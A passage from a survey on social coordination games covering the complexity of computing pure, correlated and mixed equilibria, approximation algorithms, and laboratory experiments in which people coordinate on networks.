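| Twelve, at distances of 1 and 2 | Being close | PLS-complete |

Apt and colleagues show that, for two options, the two-pass procedure runs in time proportional to the number of players plus the number of links. It calculates each player's payoffs once and then updates only the payoffs of players affected by each move.

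The hardness results all build on the cut game, where players choose one of two sides and gain from each neighbour on the opposite side. Bhalgat and colleagues credit Schäffer and Yannakakis with the proof that finding an equilibrium of this game is PLS-complete. *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) proved that the problem is still PLS-complete when no player has more than five neighbours. When each player has at most three, n players always reach an equilibrium within a number of switches proportional to n². The case of four neighbours was still open in October 2026. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes examples with four neighbours where every sequence of beneficial switches from some starting point is exponentially long but, as with the players on a line, this does not rule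 out a faster way to find an equilibrium.

Cai and Daskalakis used the cut game to prove that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete in polymatrix coordination games. Despite the name, the result doesn't cover the social coordination game. In polymatrix games, "coordination" only means that two partners always receive the same payoff from their link, and that payoff may be higher when they choose different options. As Apt and colleagues point out, the proof relies on links with negative weights, which reward players for differing, so it doesn't apply to games of pure matching.

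### Hardness from several distances

*Computational Aspects of Equilibria in Discrete Preference Games* (Lolakapuri, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2019) proves PLS-completeness for the discrete preference games of Chierichetti and colleagues, in which players want only to choose strategies close to their own favourite and to their neighbours' choices.

The proof starts from a cut game with at most five neighbours per player and assigns each player one of six colours so that neighbours have different colours. Each of the twelve options combines a colour with a side, A or B. Two options are at distance 1 if their sides differ and 2 if their sides are the same. Each player also gets two extra neighbours who never move, one at each of the two options with her colour. Her links to them are so strong that she always chooses one of those two options.

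Two neighbours in the original game have different colours, so they can no longer choose the same option. They are at distance 1 if they choose opposite sides and distance 2 if they choose the same side. Players who want to be close to a neighbour therefore want to be on the opposite side. If all options were equally distant, these neighbours would have no reason to prefer one side to the other.

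This version needs links of different strengths. With links of equal strength, Lolakapuri and colleagues still prove PLS-completeness if players put more than half of the weight on their own preference. That proof uses a separate pair of options for each player and encodes the strengths of the original links in the distances. If players put at most half of the weight on their own preference and the links are equally strong, everyone in a connected network choosing the same option is an equilibrium. A player who switched would get closer to her favourite by at most the distance she moved, and would be that same distance from each of her neighbours.

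An efficient algorithm finds a pure equilibrium if the options are positions on a tree and distance is path length. It starts every player at the root and lets players move one step away from the root whenever this lowers their cost. A player takes such a step only if more than half of the weight that attracts her lies in the branch she is entering. The other players also move only away from the root, so nobody leaves that branch afterwards and she never wants to go back. With n players and m positions, there are fewer than nm moves. The algorithm also works when influence runs one way, so an equilibrium always exists in those games too.

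Two options form a tree, but three equally distant options do not. Adding a central point would connect them in a three-armed star, which is a tree, but the algorithm would start every player at that point and might leave some there, even though it is not one of the options.

Opinions on several issues are also manageable if the distance between two people is the sum of their distances on each issue. A player's best response is then to choose her best position on each issue separately, so Lolakapuri and colleagues solve the game one issue at a time. Ishizuka and Kamiyama extend this to any game with such a distance, provided that one can solve it for each issue separately. This approach doesn't help when the options are equally distant. Four options could be represented as the answers to two yes-or-no questions, but options that differed on both questions would be twice as far apart as options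 that differed on one.

Ishizuka and Kamiyama also give an algorithm for players arranged on a grid, where each has up to four neighbours. It assumes that every option combines two features, that players in the same row have the same favourite for one feature, and that players in the same column have the same favourite for the other. The algorithm solves one game along a row and another along a column, then combines the two solutions. Ishizuka and Kamiyama describe the conditions as somewhat artificial.

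### The open case of three equally distant options

Ishizuka and Kamiyama prove that finding an equilibrium is easy with any number of equally distant options if all links have the same strength and all players give the same weight to their favourites. For a fixed weight, best responses end after O(n²) switches. The constant in this bound grows when a favourite is worth almost exactly as much as a whole number of neighbours, because a switch may then lower the potential by very little.

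A small change to the argument removes this dependence on the weight. If a favourite is worth 3.17 neighbours, for example, replacing 3.17 with 3.5 changes nobody's decisions, because a player only compares the favourite's value with a whole number of neighbours. In the new game, every beneficial switch raises the total value of favourites and matches by at least half a neighbour. The players therefore reach an equilibrium within 3n² switches, whatever the weight.

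The case closest to the social coordination game, in which links have different strengths and the numbers may be large, remains open. The 2022 paper lists the complexity of games with three or more equally distant options as a question for future work, and no later paper seems to have settled it. Pure equilibria in these games might be either easy or hard to compute, because three options can reproduce some of the conflict in a cut game.

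To see this, take a cut game whose players fall into three groups with no links inside a group. Large own values can limit the first group to options 1 and 2, the second to options 2 and 3, and the third to options 3 and 1. Two linked players then have one option in common. If differing was worth w to each of them in the cut game, let matching be worth 2w to each, and give each an extra own value of w for the option that the other can't choose. For each player, the shared option is then better than the alternative by w if the partner chooses it and worse by w otherwise. The incentives are the same in the cut game, where one side is better or worse than the other by w depending on the partner's side.

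If finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete for cut games with three such groups, it is also PLS-complete for the social coordination game with three options and equal sharing. The known result doesn't establish PLS-completeness for three groups, because a network with up to five neighbours per player may need as many as six.

### Finding a good outcome

The optimum is easy to compute when there are only two options. *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to minimum cut, which has many efficient algorithms. For the social coordination game, the graph has one point for each player and one for each option, A and B. A link joins each player to each option, with a strength equal to her own value for that option. A link also joins each pair of players, with a strength equal to their joint gain. A cut divides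 the points into two sets, with A in one and B in the other, and each player chooses the option in her set. The total strength of the links between the two sets equals the own values and joint gains that the players miss out on.

For the two firms choosing a standard, all own values and joint gains add up to 11. If both choose A, they miss out on Firm 1's value of 1 for B and Firm 2's value of 3 for B, which leaves a welfare of 7. If each chooses its favourite, they miss out on two values of 1 and the joint gain of 3, which leaves 6. Welfare is 11 minus the total they miss out on, which is the weight of the cut, so a minimum cut gives the optimum. How partners split their joint gains does not affect welfare, so it does not change the optimum.

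If partners share equally, the same method finds the outcome with the highest potential after halving the strength of each link between players. Deligkas and colleagues show that both tasks are NP-hard when players want to differ. The method works if two partners' combined payoffs in the two matching outcomes are at least as high as in the two mismatching outcomes. Otherwise, some links in the cut problem would have negative strengths.

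With three or more options, finding the optimum is NP-hard even if players want to match. Suppose that three players each have an enormous own value for a different option and nobody else has own values. The optimum then cuts the set of links with the smallest total weight that separates these three players from each other. Finding this set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Deligkas and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium is hard to find even in a game with two languages, where two groups of players prefer different ones. For example, players in the first group might gain 0.6 from each neighbour who shares language one with them and 0.4 from each who shares language two, while the second group has the opposite preference. The problem becomes easy if everyone prefers the same language, or if each group gains nothing from the other group's preferred language.

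In the social coordination game, a match is worth the same on both options, so that proof does not apply directly. But own values can create the same difficulty, even with equal sharing. Take any network and create a player for each of its points and a "monitor" for each of its links:

- Each monitor gains a large amount G from matching a player who always chooses A, and a small amount δ from matching each of the two players at the ends of her link. She also has an own value of G − δ for B.
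- Each end player has an own value of 1 for B and none for A. She also has a companion who cares only about matching her, and they gain 2 each when they match.

An end player and her companion are stable together on either option, because neither would switch alone. A monitor stays on A if at least one of her end players is there, because she gets at least G + δ on A and at most G on B. If both end players are on B, she switches to B, where she gets G + δ instead of G. If G is large enough, the best equilibrium keeps every monitor on A. If δ is also small enough, it does so with as few end players on A as possible. Finding this equilibrium therefore means finding the smallest set of points that includes an end of every link, which is NP-hard.

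However, a fairly good equilibrium is easy to find in this case. A planner can compute the optimum with a minimum cut and then run the two-pass procedure from there. Every move benefits the player who makes it, so we can apply the earlier bound for players who start at the optimum. With equal sharing and two options, the result is an exact equilibrium with at least two thirds of the optimal welfare.

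Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) ask whether an outcome that is hard to compute is a plausible prediction of what people will do, in a longer paper aimed at economists, *Some coordination problems are harder than others*. The language game is simple enough that researchers have used it to introduce game theory to school students, yet even a computer may be unable to find its best equilibrium. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among large games, so it doesn't show how difficult it would be for a small group to find that equilibrium.

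### Finding an approximate equilibrium

In the social coordination game, the one-shot procedure finds a 1.618-approximate equilibrium in at most n moves, regardless of how hard it is to find an exact one. Cut games have no such simple procedure. Bhalgat and colleagues gave the first constant-factor approximation algorithm for them, which efficiently finds a (3 + ε)-approximate equilibrium for any ε > 0. It also works for party affiliation games, in which players have friends as well as enemies.

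Even if players switch only when they improve their utility by some minimum percentage, they can need exponentially many switches when that percentage is very small, as Bhalgat and colleagues show by constructing such cut games. This happens because players' links differ enormously in weight, so a switch that is important to a player with light links may hardly change the potential.

The algorithm therefore sorts players into layers by the total weight of their links, with the heaviest at the top. It moves a player down a layer if less than half of her weight goes to players in her own layer or above. No player has to move down more than once. The algorithm then works from the top layer to the bottom. In each layer, players switch whenever they can improve their utility by at least a small percentage, ignoring everyone in lower layers. When they stop, the algorithm fixes their choices. Players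 in the same layer have similar total weights, so each switch raises the potential by a reasonable amount and the process ends quickly.

The factor of 3 comes from a special property of these games, which is that each link gives a player a payoff on exactly one of her two sides. Her payoffs from the two sides therefore add up to her total weight. Suppose this weight is 100, and 50 of it comes from her own layer and above. When her layer settles, she gets at least about 25 from those links, since otherwise she would get more by switching sides. Even if the players in lower layers all later make choices that are bad for her, she keeps the 25. Switching would then give her at most 75, which is three times as much.

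*Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) reduced the factor for cut games to 2.7371. Its algorithm also handles heavy players before light ones. Before fixing the heavy players' choices, it makes sure that no group of lighter players could change sides together and multiply its contribution to the potential by more than 2.7371. This limits how much the lighter players' later moves can harm the players whose choices are already fixed. Earlier algorithms moved one player at a time in this step, which gave a limit of 3. The new algorithm uses an optimization method that can find a whole group to move at once.

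An outcome with nearly the highest potential need not be an approximate equilibrium. If a player's links have a total weight of 1 in a network with a total weight of a million, she could be on the worst side and get nothing even though the potential is within a millionth of its maximum.

This approach fails in matching games with restricted options, because the potential can be zero at an equilibrium where everyone is stuck on a private option and very high at one where everyone shares a common option. A player's two payoffs also no longer add up to her total weight, because her partners may be on options she can't choose. The algorithm might fix a player on a private option worth 1 to her, and then 100 lighter players, each worth 1 to her, might gather on the common option, so that she could improve her utility by a factor of 100 by switching to it.

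With equal sharing, players can reach a 2-approximate equilibrium through their own switches, though this may take a very large number of them. This is better than the situation in general congestion games, where players choose among shared resources. Bhalgat and colleagues cite a proof that finding an α-approximate equilibrium in those games is PLS-complete for every α.

### Games with slightly random payoffs

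The examples that force players into exponentially many switches depend on exact numbers. *Smoothed analysis* tests how fragile these examples are by letting an adversary choose the game, adding small random errors to its numbers, and estimating how many steps the search takes on average.

Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved that small random errors usually make cut games easy if the number of neighbours per player grows at most logarithmically with the number of players. With high probability, the number of steps is then polynomial in the number of players and the inverse of the size of the errors, whatever the order of switches. Together, their two results show that cut games on the same kind of sparse network can be PLS-complete in the worst case but easy after small random errors.

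*On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2024) extends this to network coordination games, where partners receive a common payoff that can depend on both their choices. The expected number of switches is polynomial if each player has at most a fixed number of neighbours, however many options there are. It is also polynomial if the number of options is fixed and the number of neighbours grows at most logarithmically. An earlier bound for a fixed number of options grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

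These bounds hold from any starting outcome and for any order of beneficial switches, so they also apply to players who act without a planner. But they do not quite settle the open case of three equally distant options, even on sparse networks. If each pair of choices by two partners has its own random error, mismatched partners also receive small payoffs, so the perturbed game is no longer a pure matching game.

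## Randomised and correlated play

Nash's theorem guarantees that every social coordination game has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which players randomise independently and nobody can raise her expected utility by choosing differently. Since this equilibrium is exact, using a 1.618-approximate pure equilibrium instead needs a justification.

The ring of three, where each player gains only from matching the next, is a good test, because no pure outcome in it has a stability factor below √2. (The figures for mixed and correlated equilibria of specific coordination games below are calculated here, not published results.)

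### Randomising in the ring of three

Each player values her favourite at √2 and her second option, which is the next player's favourite, at 1. Matching the next player adds 1 to her payoff. She never chooses the remaining option, because it gives her at most 1 and her favourite gives her at least √2.

Suppose the next player chooses her own favourite with probability p. A player's second option gives her an average payoff of 1 + p, while her favourite gives her √2. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so p must be √2 − 1, about 0.414. In the mixed equilibrium, every player chooses her favourite with this probability and her second option otherwise.

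The game has no other mixed equilibrium. If player 2 chose her favourite more often than this, player 1 would always join her. Player 3 would then have no reason to leave her own favourite, so player 2 would always join player 3, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out a lower probability.

Each player expects √2, so the expected welfare is 3√2, or 4.243. A player could get √2 for certain by always choosing her favourite, so on average the players gain nothing from the chance to match. About 20% of the time, all three choose their second options, nobody matches, and welfare is only 3. If all three chose the same option, welfare would be 5.414.

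### Adding a mediator

The players can do better if something coordinates their random choices. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, describe a reliable party who can recommend options but can't enforce them. This mediator draws an outcome from a probability distribution μ that everybody knows, then privately tells each player her own part of it. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey. For every player i, every option k that the mediator might recommend to her and every alternative l, this requires

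$$\sum_{s:\,s_i=k}\mu(s)\,\big[u_i(s)-u_i(l,s_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0,$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the list of the other players' choices. A mixed equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's option independently.

In the ring, the mediator can only recommend favourites and second options, since nobody would obey a recommendation to choose the remaining option. Welfare depends on how many players choose their second option:

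| Players on their second option | Welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 4.243 |
| One | 4.828 |
| Two | 4.414 |
| Three | 3 |

The mediator would therefore like to pick one player at random, send her to her second option and keep the other two on their favourites. But a player told to choose her favourite would know that the next player had a 50% chance of being on her own favourite. Joining the next player would give her 1.5 on average, so she would disobey. She obeys only if that chance is at most 41.4%.

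To lower it, the mediator sometimes sends two players to their second options. The one player left on her favourite then has nobody to join. Let q be the probability that the mediator sends one player to her second option and 1 − q the probability that it sends two. A given player hears "favourite" with probability (1 + q)/3, and she and the next player both hear it with probability q/3. The condition for obedience is thus

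$$\frac{q}{1+q}\;\le\;\sqrt2-1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.707.$$

At the highest permitted q, expected welfare is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(2+2\sqrt2)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)(3+\sqrt2)\;=\;4+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\;\approx\;4.707.$$

A player told to choose her second option is glad to obey, because she expects 1.77 there instead of 1.41.

No correlated equilibrium has higher welfare. If the mediator ever sent none or all of the players to their second options, it could send two of them instead, which would raise welfare and leave everyone willing to obey. Treating the three players alike doesn't lower the highest achievable welfare, since averaging a correlated equilibrium over the three positions in the ring gives another with the same welfare.

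| | Expected welfare | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.243 | 78% |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 4.707 | 87% |
| √2-approximate pure equilibrium with everyone on one option | 5.414 | 100% |

The mediator could reach the optimum if players had to decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. It would pick one of the three options at random and recommend it to everyone. Each player expects 1.80 from this arrangement and 1.75 from committing to her favourite, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because when the mediator recommends option 1, player 2 gets 1 by obeying and could get √2 from her own favourite.

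### When an exact random equilibrium is better

Anshelevich and Sekar favour approximate equilibria partly because they are easier to put into practice than mixed ones. How much this matters depends on whether players can switch after the lottery. A firm that picks a technical standard by lottery will soon see which standards the other firms have picked. In the ring, some player can then multiply her utility by √2 by switching, whatever the lottery produces. The outcome lasts only if players are as reluctant to switch as they would have to be at the optimum, and its welfare is lower.

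The case for randomising is stronger if people choose afresh each time without seeing the others' choices, as when friends each go to a café in the evening without calling first. Even then, a player has no reason to use exactly the right probabilities, because in the mixed equilibrium of the ring any others would serve her equally well. But if she used others, the player who wants to match her would no longer be indifferent between the options. A mediator removes this difficulty, but the players have to trust it to draw its recommendations fairly and keep them private.

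Exact stability has a clear advantage when options are restricted, because there may then be no stability factor that players could plausibly accept. For example, in the restricted ring where players get 10 for their favourite, 1 for their other option and 99 for a match, some player can always increase her utility tenfold. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses her favourite with probability 1/11 and expects a utility of 10, so expected welfare is 30. A mediator can raise this to 111.9, compared with an optimum of 120, by sending one player to her second option a tenth of the time and two players the rest of the time. Everyone is willing to obey these instructions.

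Ashlagi and colleagues define the *mediation value* as the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best mixed equilibrium. They prove that it is at most 4/3 in games with two players and two options each, but has no upper limit once there is a third player or one of the two players has a third option. It is 1.11 in the original ring and 3.73 in the restricted one, where it grows without limit as matching becomes more valuable. In the main model, where every option is open, it is at most m, because even the worst mixed equilibrium has at least 1/m of the optimal welfare.

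Randomising does not help the two firms that prefer different standards. Firm 1 gets at least 3 from standard A and at most 2.5 from B, so it will choose A whatever a mediator recommends, and Firm 2 will likewise choose B. Their only correlated equilibrium is therefore to choose different standards, although agreeing on one has higher welfare and is a 1.2-approximate equilibrium.

The same is true, on a larger scale, of the game with one main beneficiary. Player 1's partners always get more from their favourites than from joining her, so they would not follow any recommendation to join her. The best correlated equilibrium is therefore no better than the best pure one, which loses almost two thirds of the optimal welfare. Randomising ensures that an equilibrium exists, but it may not improve welfare over the best pure equilibrium.

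### Finding a correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibria are relatively easy to compute because the conditions on the mediator's probabilities are linear. Linear programming can therefore find the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. The ring of three has only 27 outcomes, but the number grows exponentially with the number of players.

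For larger games, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way to avoid listing the outcomes. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Sandholm, 2026) states that their algorithm needs an efficient way to compute expected utilities when players randomise independently. This is easy in a social coordination game, where a player's expected utility is her expected own value plus the sum of each matching gain times the probability of that match. An efficient algorithm can therefore find an exact correlated equilibrium of any social coordination game, including games with no pure equilibrium.

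The equilibrium it finds may have low welfare. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman, 2015) proves that in many-player games with short descriptions, it is NP-hard in general to find a correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one. This matters less for social coordination games, because all their correlated equilibria have at least 1/m of the optimal welfare.

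Finding the best correlated equilibrium is still NP-hard when there are three or more options. In the earlier game that makes the optimum hard to compute, three players have enormous own values for different options and nobody else has any. With equal sharing, the outcome with the highest welfare also has the highest potential, so it is a pure equilibrium. The best correlated equilibrium therefore has the optimal welfare, which is NP-hard to compute. The problem is tractable if the network of partners is a tree. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, give an efficient method for polymatrix games on trees, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour. Adding each player's own values to her payoffs from one of her links puts social coordination games in this form.

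### Finding a mixed equilibrium

Equilibria are harder to compute when players randomise independently, because the probability of an outcome is then a product of the players' probabilities and the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) shows that finding a mixed equilibrium in network coordination games is CLS-complete, even with two options per player. In these polymatrix games, partners always receive the same payoff as each other, but they may get more when they choose different options.

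CLS (*continuous local search*) is the overlap of PLS and PPAD, two classes of problems that always have solutions. Problems in PLS have solutions because local search must end, and problems in PPAD have them by a fixed-point argument like the one behind Nash's theorem. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD. In a network coordination game, local search also leads to a pure equilibrium, which counts as a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium of such a game is in both classes. CLS-complete problems are the hardest in CLS, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for one.

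The proof starts from a problem already known to be CLS-complete. The input is a quadratic polynomial in variables between 0 and 1, and the task is to find a point where no small change to any variable improves the polynomial's value to first order. The mixed equilibria of a two-option network coordination game are such points for the game's potential, where each variable is one player's probability of choosing a given option. But the potential contains no squared variables, because no player has a link to herself, so Anagnostides and colleagues have to remove the squares from the original polynomial.

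They replace each variable by two copies and each square by the product of the copies. This works only if the copies end up equal, which is not automatic. Suppose we want to minimise z² − z, whose only solution is z = 1/2. With copies x and y, the new problem is to minimise

$$xy-\frac{x+y}{2}.$$

The point x = y = 1/2 satisfies the conditions, but so does x = 1, y = 0, because changing either copy alone would only raise the value. The second point is useless, since neither 0 nor 1 solves the original problem. Such points can't all be eliminated, because a potential without squares always has an optimum where every variable is 0 or 1, and this optimum is a pure equilibrium of the game.

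Anagnostides and colleagues make these points useful by adding control variables, which allow two ways to read off a solution:

- If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium conditions force the corresponding copies to agree, and their common value solves the original problem.
- If every control variable is 0 or 1, together they form a solution to a cut game that encodes a search for the same answer on a fine grid.

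Every equilibrium, pure or mixed, therefore reveals a solution to the original problem.

The cut game also prevents this hardness result from applying to two-option matching games, because some links in the constructed games reward players for choosing differently, which never happens in a social coordination game. When players only want to match and have two options, the two-pass procedure quickly finds a pure equilibrium, which is also a mixed equilibrium. With three or more options and equal sharing, finding a mixed equilibrium is still in CLS, but the proof doesn't show whether it is hard.

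### Additive approximation in polymatrix games

Exact mixed equilibria seem hard to find in polymatrix games, so researchers look for approximate ones. They nearly always rescale each player's total payoff to run from 0 to 1 and use the additive definition. Under this definition, no player in an *ε-equilibrium* can raise her expected payoff by more than ε.

For two options per player, the best known efficient algorithm achieves an ε of 0.191 (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, October 2026). Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues proved in *Pure-Circuit* (2022) that the problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088. Nobody knows which values between these an efficient algorithm can achieve.

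A simpler algorithm already reached 0.2. It uses the difference between a player's expected payoffs from her two options, which is linear in the other players' probabilities and lies between −1 and 1. If one option can never be worse than the other by more than 0.2, the algorithm fixes the player on it and continues with the rest. For every player who remains, the difference can rise above 0.2 and fall below −0.2. When all the remaining players randomise evenly, the difference is halfway between its two extremes, so it lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Randomising evenly therefore gives each of them at most 0.2 less than her better option would.

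Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos improve on this by making the players with a clear preference randomise too. Such a player chooses her better option with probability 0.809 and the other with probability 0.191, while undecided players still randomise evenly. A player with a clear preference loses at most 0.191. Because every probability now lies between 0.191 and 0.809, the undecided players must be closer to indifference than before, and they also lose at most 0.191.

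The hardness proof uses players as the gates of a logic circuit that may contain loops. A NOT gate, for example, is a player who gets 1 for choosing differently from a particular neighbour and 0 for choosing the same. Social coordination games contain no such players, so the bound of 0.088 does not apply to them.

An ε of 0.191 can't be compared with a stability factor of 1.618, because the stability factor measures a player's possible gain against what she has now, while ε measures it against the whole range of her possible payoffs. In the restricted ring with matching worth 99, suppose all three players choose their second options. Each has 1 and could get 10 from her favourite. Her payoffs range from 1 to 100, so the possible gain of 9 is an ε of only 0.09, even though it would multiply her utility by ten. If matching becomes more valuable and the favourite is adjusted as before, this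 ε tends to zero while the factor grows without limit. Conversely, a player who has 0.8 on the rescaled range and could get 1 has an ε of 0.2 but a factor of just 1.25.

The stability factors in social coordination games apply to definite choices. In an ε-equilibrium, players may instead choose at random, and the resulting choices may leave them with a lot to gain by switching.

### Lower bounds after October 2026

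A planner may want an ε-equilibrium with high welfare. *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2017) proves that deciding whether a polymatrix game has an ε-equilibrium with at least a given welfare is NP-complete for every ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 1, every combination of strategies is an ε-equilibrium, so the difficulty there comes entirely from the welfare target.

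For two-player games, the corresponding lower bounds covered ε below 1/8 and relied on stronger assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so proofs that assume it no longer establish their bounds. The NP-completeness result for polymatrix games doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

Slightly weaker versions of the lost bounds may survive. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the new algorithms for 3-SAT are only a little faster than exponential. For n variables, their running time is

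$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is consistent with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any fixed δ > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

Lower bounds for finding any approximate equilibrium, regardless of its welfare, usually rest on a separate assumption called PPAD-ETH, which concerns the time needed to solve the hardest problems in PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, note that the new algorithms don't directly contradict this assumption, because its original wording allows speedups of that size. Under PPAD-ETH, they prove that for every ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no efficient algorithm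 finds an ε-equilibrium in all games. Polymatrix games are easier, since an efficient algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium with ε arbitrarily close to 1/2 for any number of players.

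## Laboratory experiments with people

The bounds in the earlier sections describe the worst case. Experimenters have also paid people to play games in which the players want to match but prefer different options. None of the studies below measured a stability factor, but several published their payoffs, so one can calculate how much a subject could have gained by switching.

### Agreement or nothing

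Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, gave 36 students one position each in a network with about 101 links. Each student chose red or blue, saw only the colours of her neighbours, and could change colour as often as she liked for one minute. The students were paid only if all 36 chose the same colour in time. Each student then earned $1.25 if it was the colour she preferred and $0.75 if it was the other. When preferences were strong, these amounts were $1.50 and $0.50.

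The students played 81 games and agreed in 55 of them, after 44 seconds on average. In 27 of the games, the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected students preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The group agreed in 24 of these games, always on the colour that the well-connected minority preferred. The majority usually chose its own colour quickly at first and then switched.

A group can agree on a colour without maximizing its total payoff. With a minority of six and the weaker preferences, agreeing on the minority's colour pays the group $30 in total, while agreeing on the majority's colour pays $42. With strong preferences on both sides, the totals are $24 and $48.

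In the other 54 games, two groups of 18 students preferred different colours, and only 31 games ended in agreement. Students agreed more often when most links ran between the two groups (14 of 18 games) than when links were balanced or mostly within a group (17 of 36). Kearns and colleagues suggest that students who could see the opposing preference around them tried the other colour earlier. Across all 81 games, agreement was least common when both sides had strong preferences (14 of 27 games). When one side had a strong preference and the other a weak one, 22 of 27 games ended in agreement, 18 of them on the colour preferred by the side that cared more.

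Students who stuck to their own colour in the opening seconds tended to earn more over the session. But even the highest earner accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 agreements, and everyone else did so more often.

The stability factor is of little use here. Once everyone agrees, a player who switches alone gets nothing. If time runs out with at least two players on each colour, nobody could have gained by switching alone, so the outcome is an exact equilibrium in which everyone gets zero. If only one player holds out, she could go from zero to a positive payment by switching, so the factor is infinite. In the social coordination game, by contrast, players receive a separate payoff for each match.

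In *Connected Coordination*, McCubbins, Paturi and Weller (2009) also paid subjects only for complete success, but the subjects had to choose different colours from their neighbours. Four groups of 16 played 104 games of up to three minutes on five networks, each with exactly two correct colourings. Everyone earned $1 for success, and in most games one of a subject's two colours earned her a bonus of $1 to $4. She therefore got the bonus in only one of the two solutions, so the groups faced the same kind of conflict as in a matching game.

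| Bonus | Games solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 19 |
| $1 | 3 of 6 |
| $2 | 14 of 25 |
| $3 | 13 of 30 |
| $4 | 6 of 24 |

A computer could find a correct colouring of such a network immediately, and the groups nearly always found one when they had nothing to disagree about. So the failures seem to come from the conflict over who gets the bonus. A bigger bonus reduced success most on sparse networks, such as a plain ring.

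According to Enemark and McCubbins's *Good Edge, Bad Edge*, adding links to a network makes coordination harder if the links rule out some of the solutions, and easier if they are redundant. McCubbins and Weller (2020), in *Coordination, Communication, and Information*, found that well-connected people can help a group coordinate, but only if the others know enough about the network to identify them. Kearns and colleagues note that networks with a few very well-connected members made agreement easier in their experiment but had caused difficulties in an earlier experiment on choosing different colours.

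People's choices are also easier to predict on some networks than on others. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019) had 240 subjects play repeated Battle of the Sexes games with their neighbours. According to Utrecht University's *Mathematical network model for the ‘Battle of the Sexes’ experimentally tested*, the subjects' behaviour matched computer simulations closely on centralised networks and poorly on random ones. Tightly clustered networks produced a greater mix of choices.

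### When people choose their partners

In *Integration and Diversity*, Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (2019) used payoffs closer to those of the social coordination game. In each group of 15, eight subjects preferred one option and seven the other. A subject who chose her favourite earned 4 points plus 4 for each partner who chose the same option. If she chose the other option, she earned 2 points plus 2 for each partner who matched her. In the main model, by contrast, a match is worth the same on either option. The groups stayed together for 20 paid rounds.

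If everyone is linked to everyone else, there are three pure equilibria, and two of them matter here:

| Outcome | Each of the eight | Each of the seven | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the majority's favourite | 60 | 30 | 690 |
| Each on her own favourite | 32 | 28 | 452 |

The optimum is for everyone to choose the majority's favourite, and even the minority prefers this outcome. When the experimenters imposed the complete network, five of six groups settled on it. The majority chose its favourite almost from the start. About 40% of the minority went along at once, and more than 80% had done so by the tenth round.

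In six other groups, subjects first chose their partners, at no cost, and then their options. They formed about 95 of the 105 possible links, so the network was nearly the same as before. But all six groups split, with each side choosing the option it preferred. The same happened in six groups that paid for each link and in six that received a small subsidy per link.

The missing links explain only part of this. Goyal and colleagues imposed two nearly complete networks, modelled on those that subjects had formed, on 12 new groups. Seven groups split, four agreed on the majority's favourite and one agreed on the minority's. A dislike of inequality does not explain the difference, because the payoffs were the same whether or not subjects chose their links. Goyal and colleagues think that subjects used links to settle a complicated problem quickly. The minority's average earnings over the 20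 rounds were about the same whether links were chosen or imposed, because the groups with imposed links took many rounds to agree.

The size of the minority also mattered. With 12 subjects against three, groups agreed on the majority's favourite whether or not subjects chose their own links. With these group sizes and the payoffs above, a split would not be an equilibrium on a complete network, because a minority member would get 12 from her favourite and 26 by switching alone, 2.17 times as much.

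Ellwardt, Hernández and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict and segregation in networks*, found that groups split by preference even when only three of the 15 members held the minority preference. They had 120 subjects play 20 paid rounds and formed new groups every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Proposing a link cost 2 points whether or not the other person accepted. Subjects earned 6 points plus 6 per match for choosing their favourite option, and 4 points plus 4 per match for choosing the other. They chose their favourites 99.3% of the time and linked almost exclusively with people who shared their preference.

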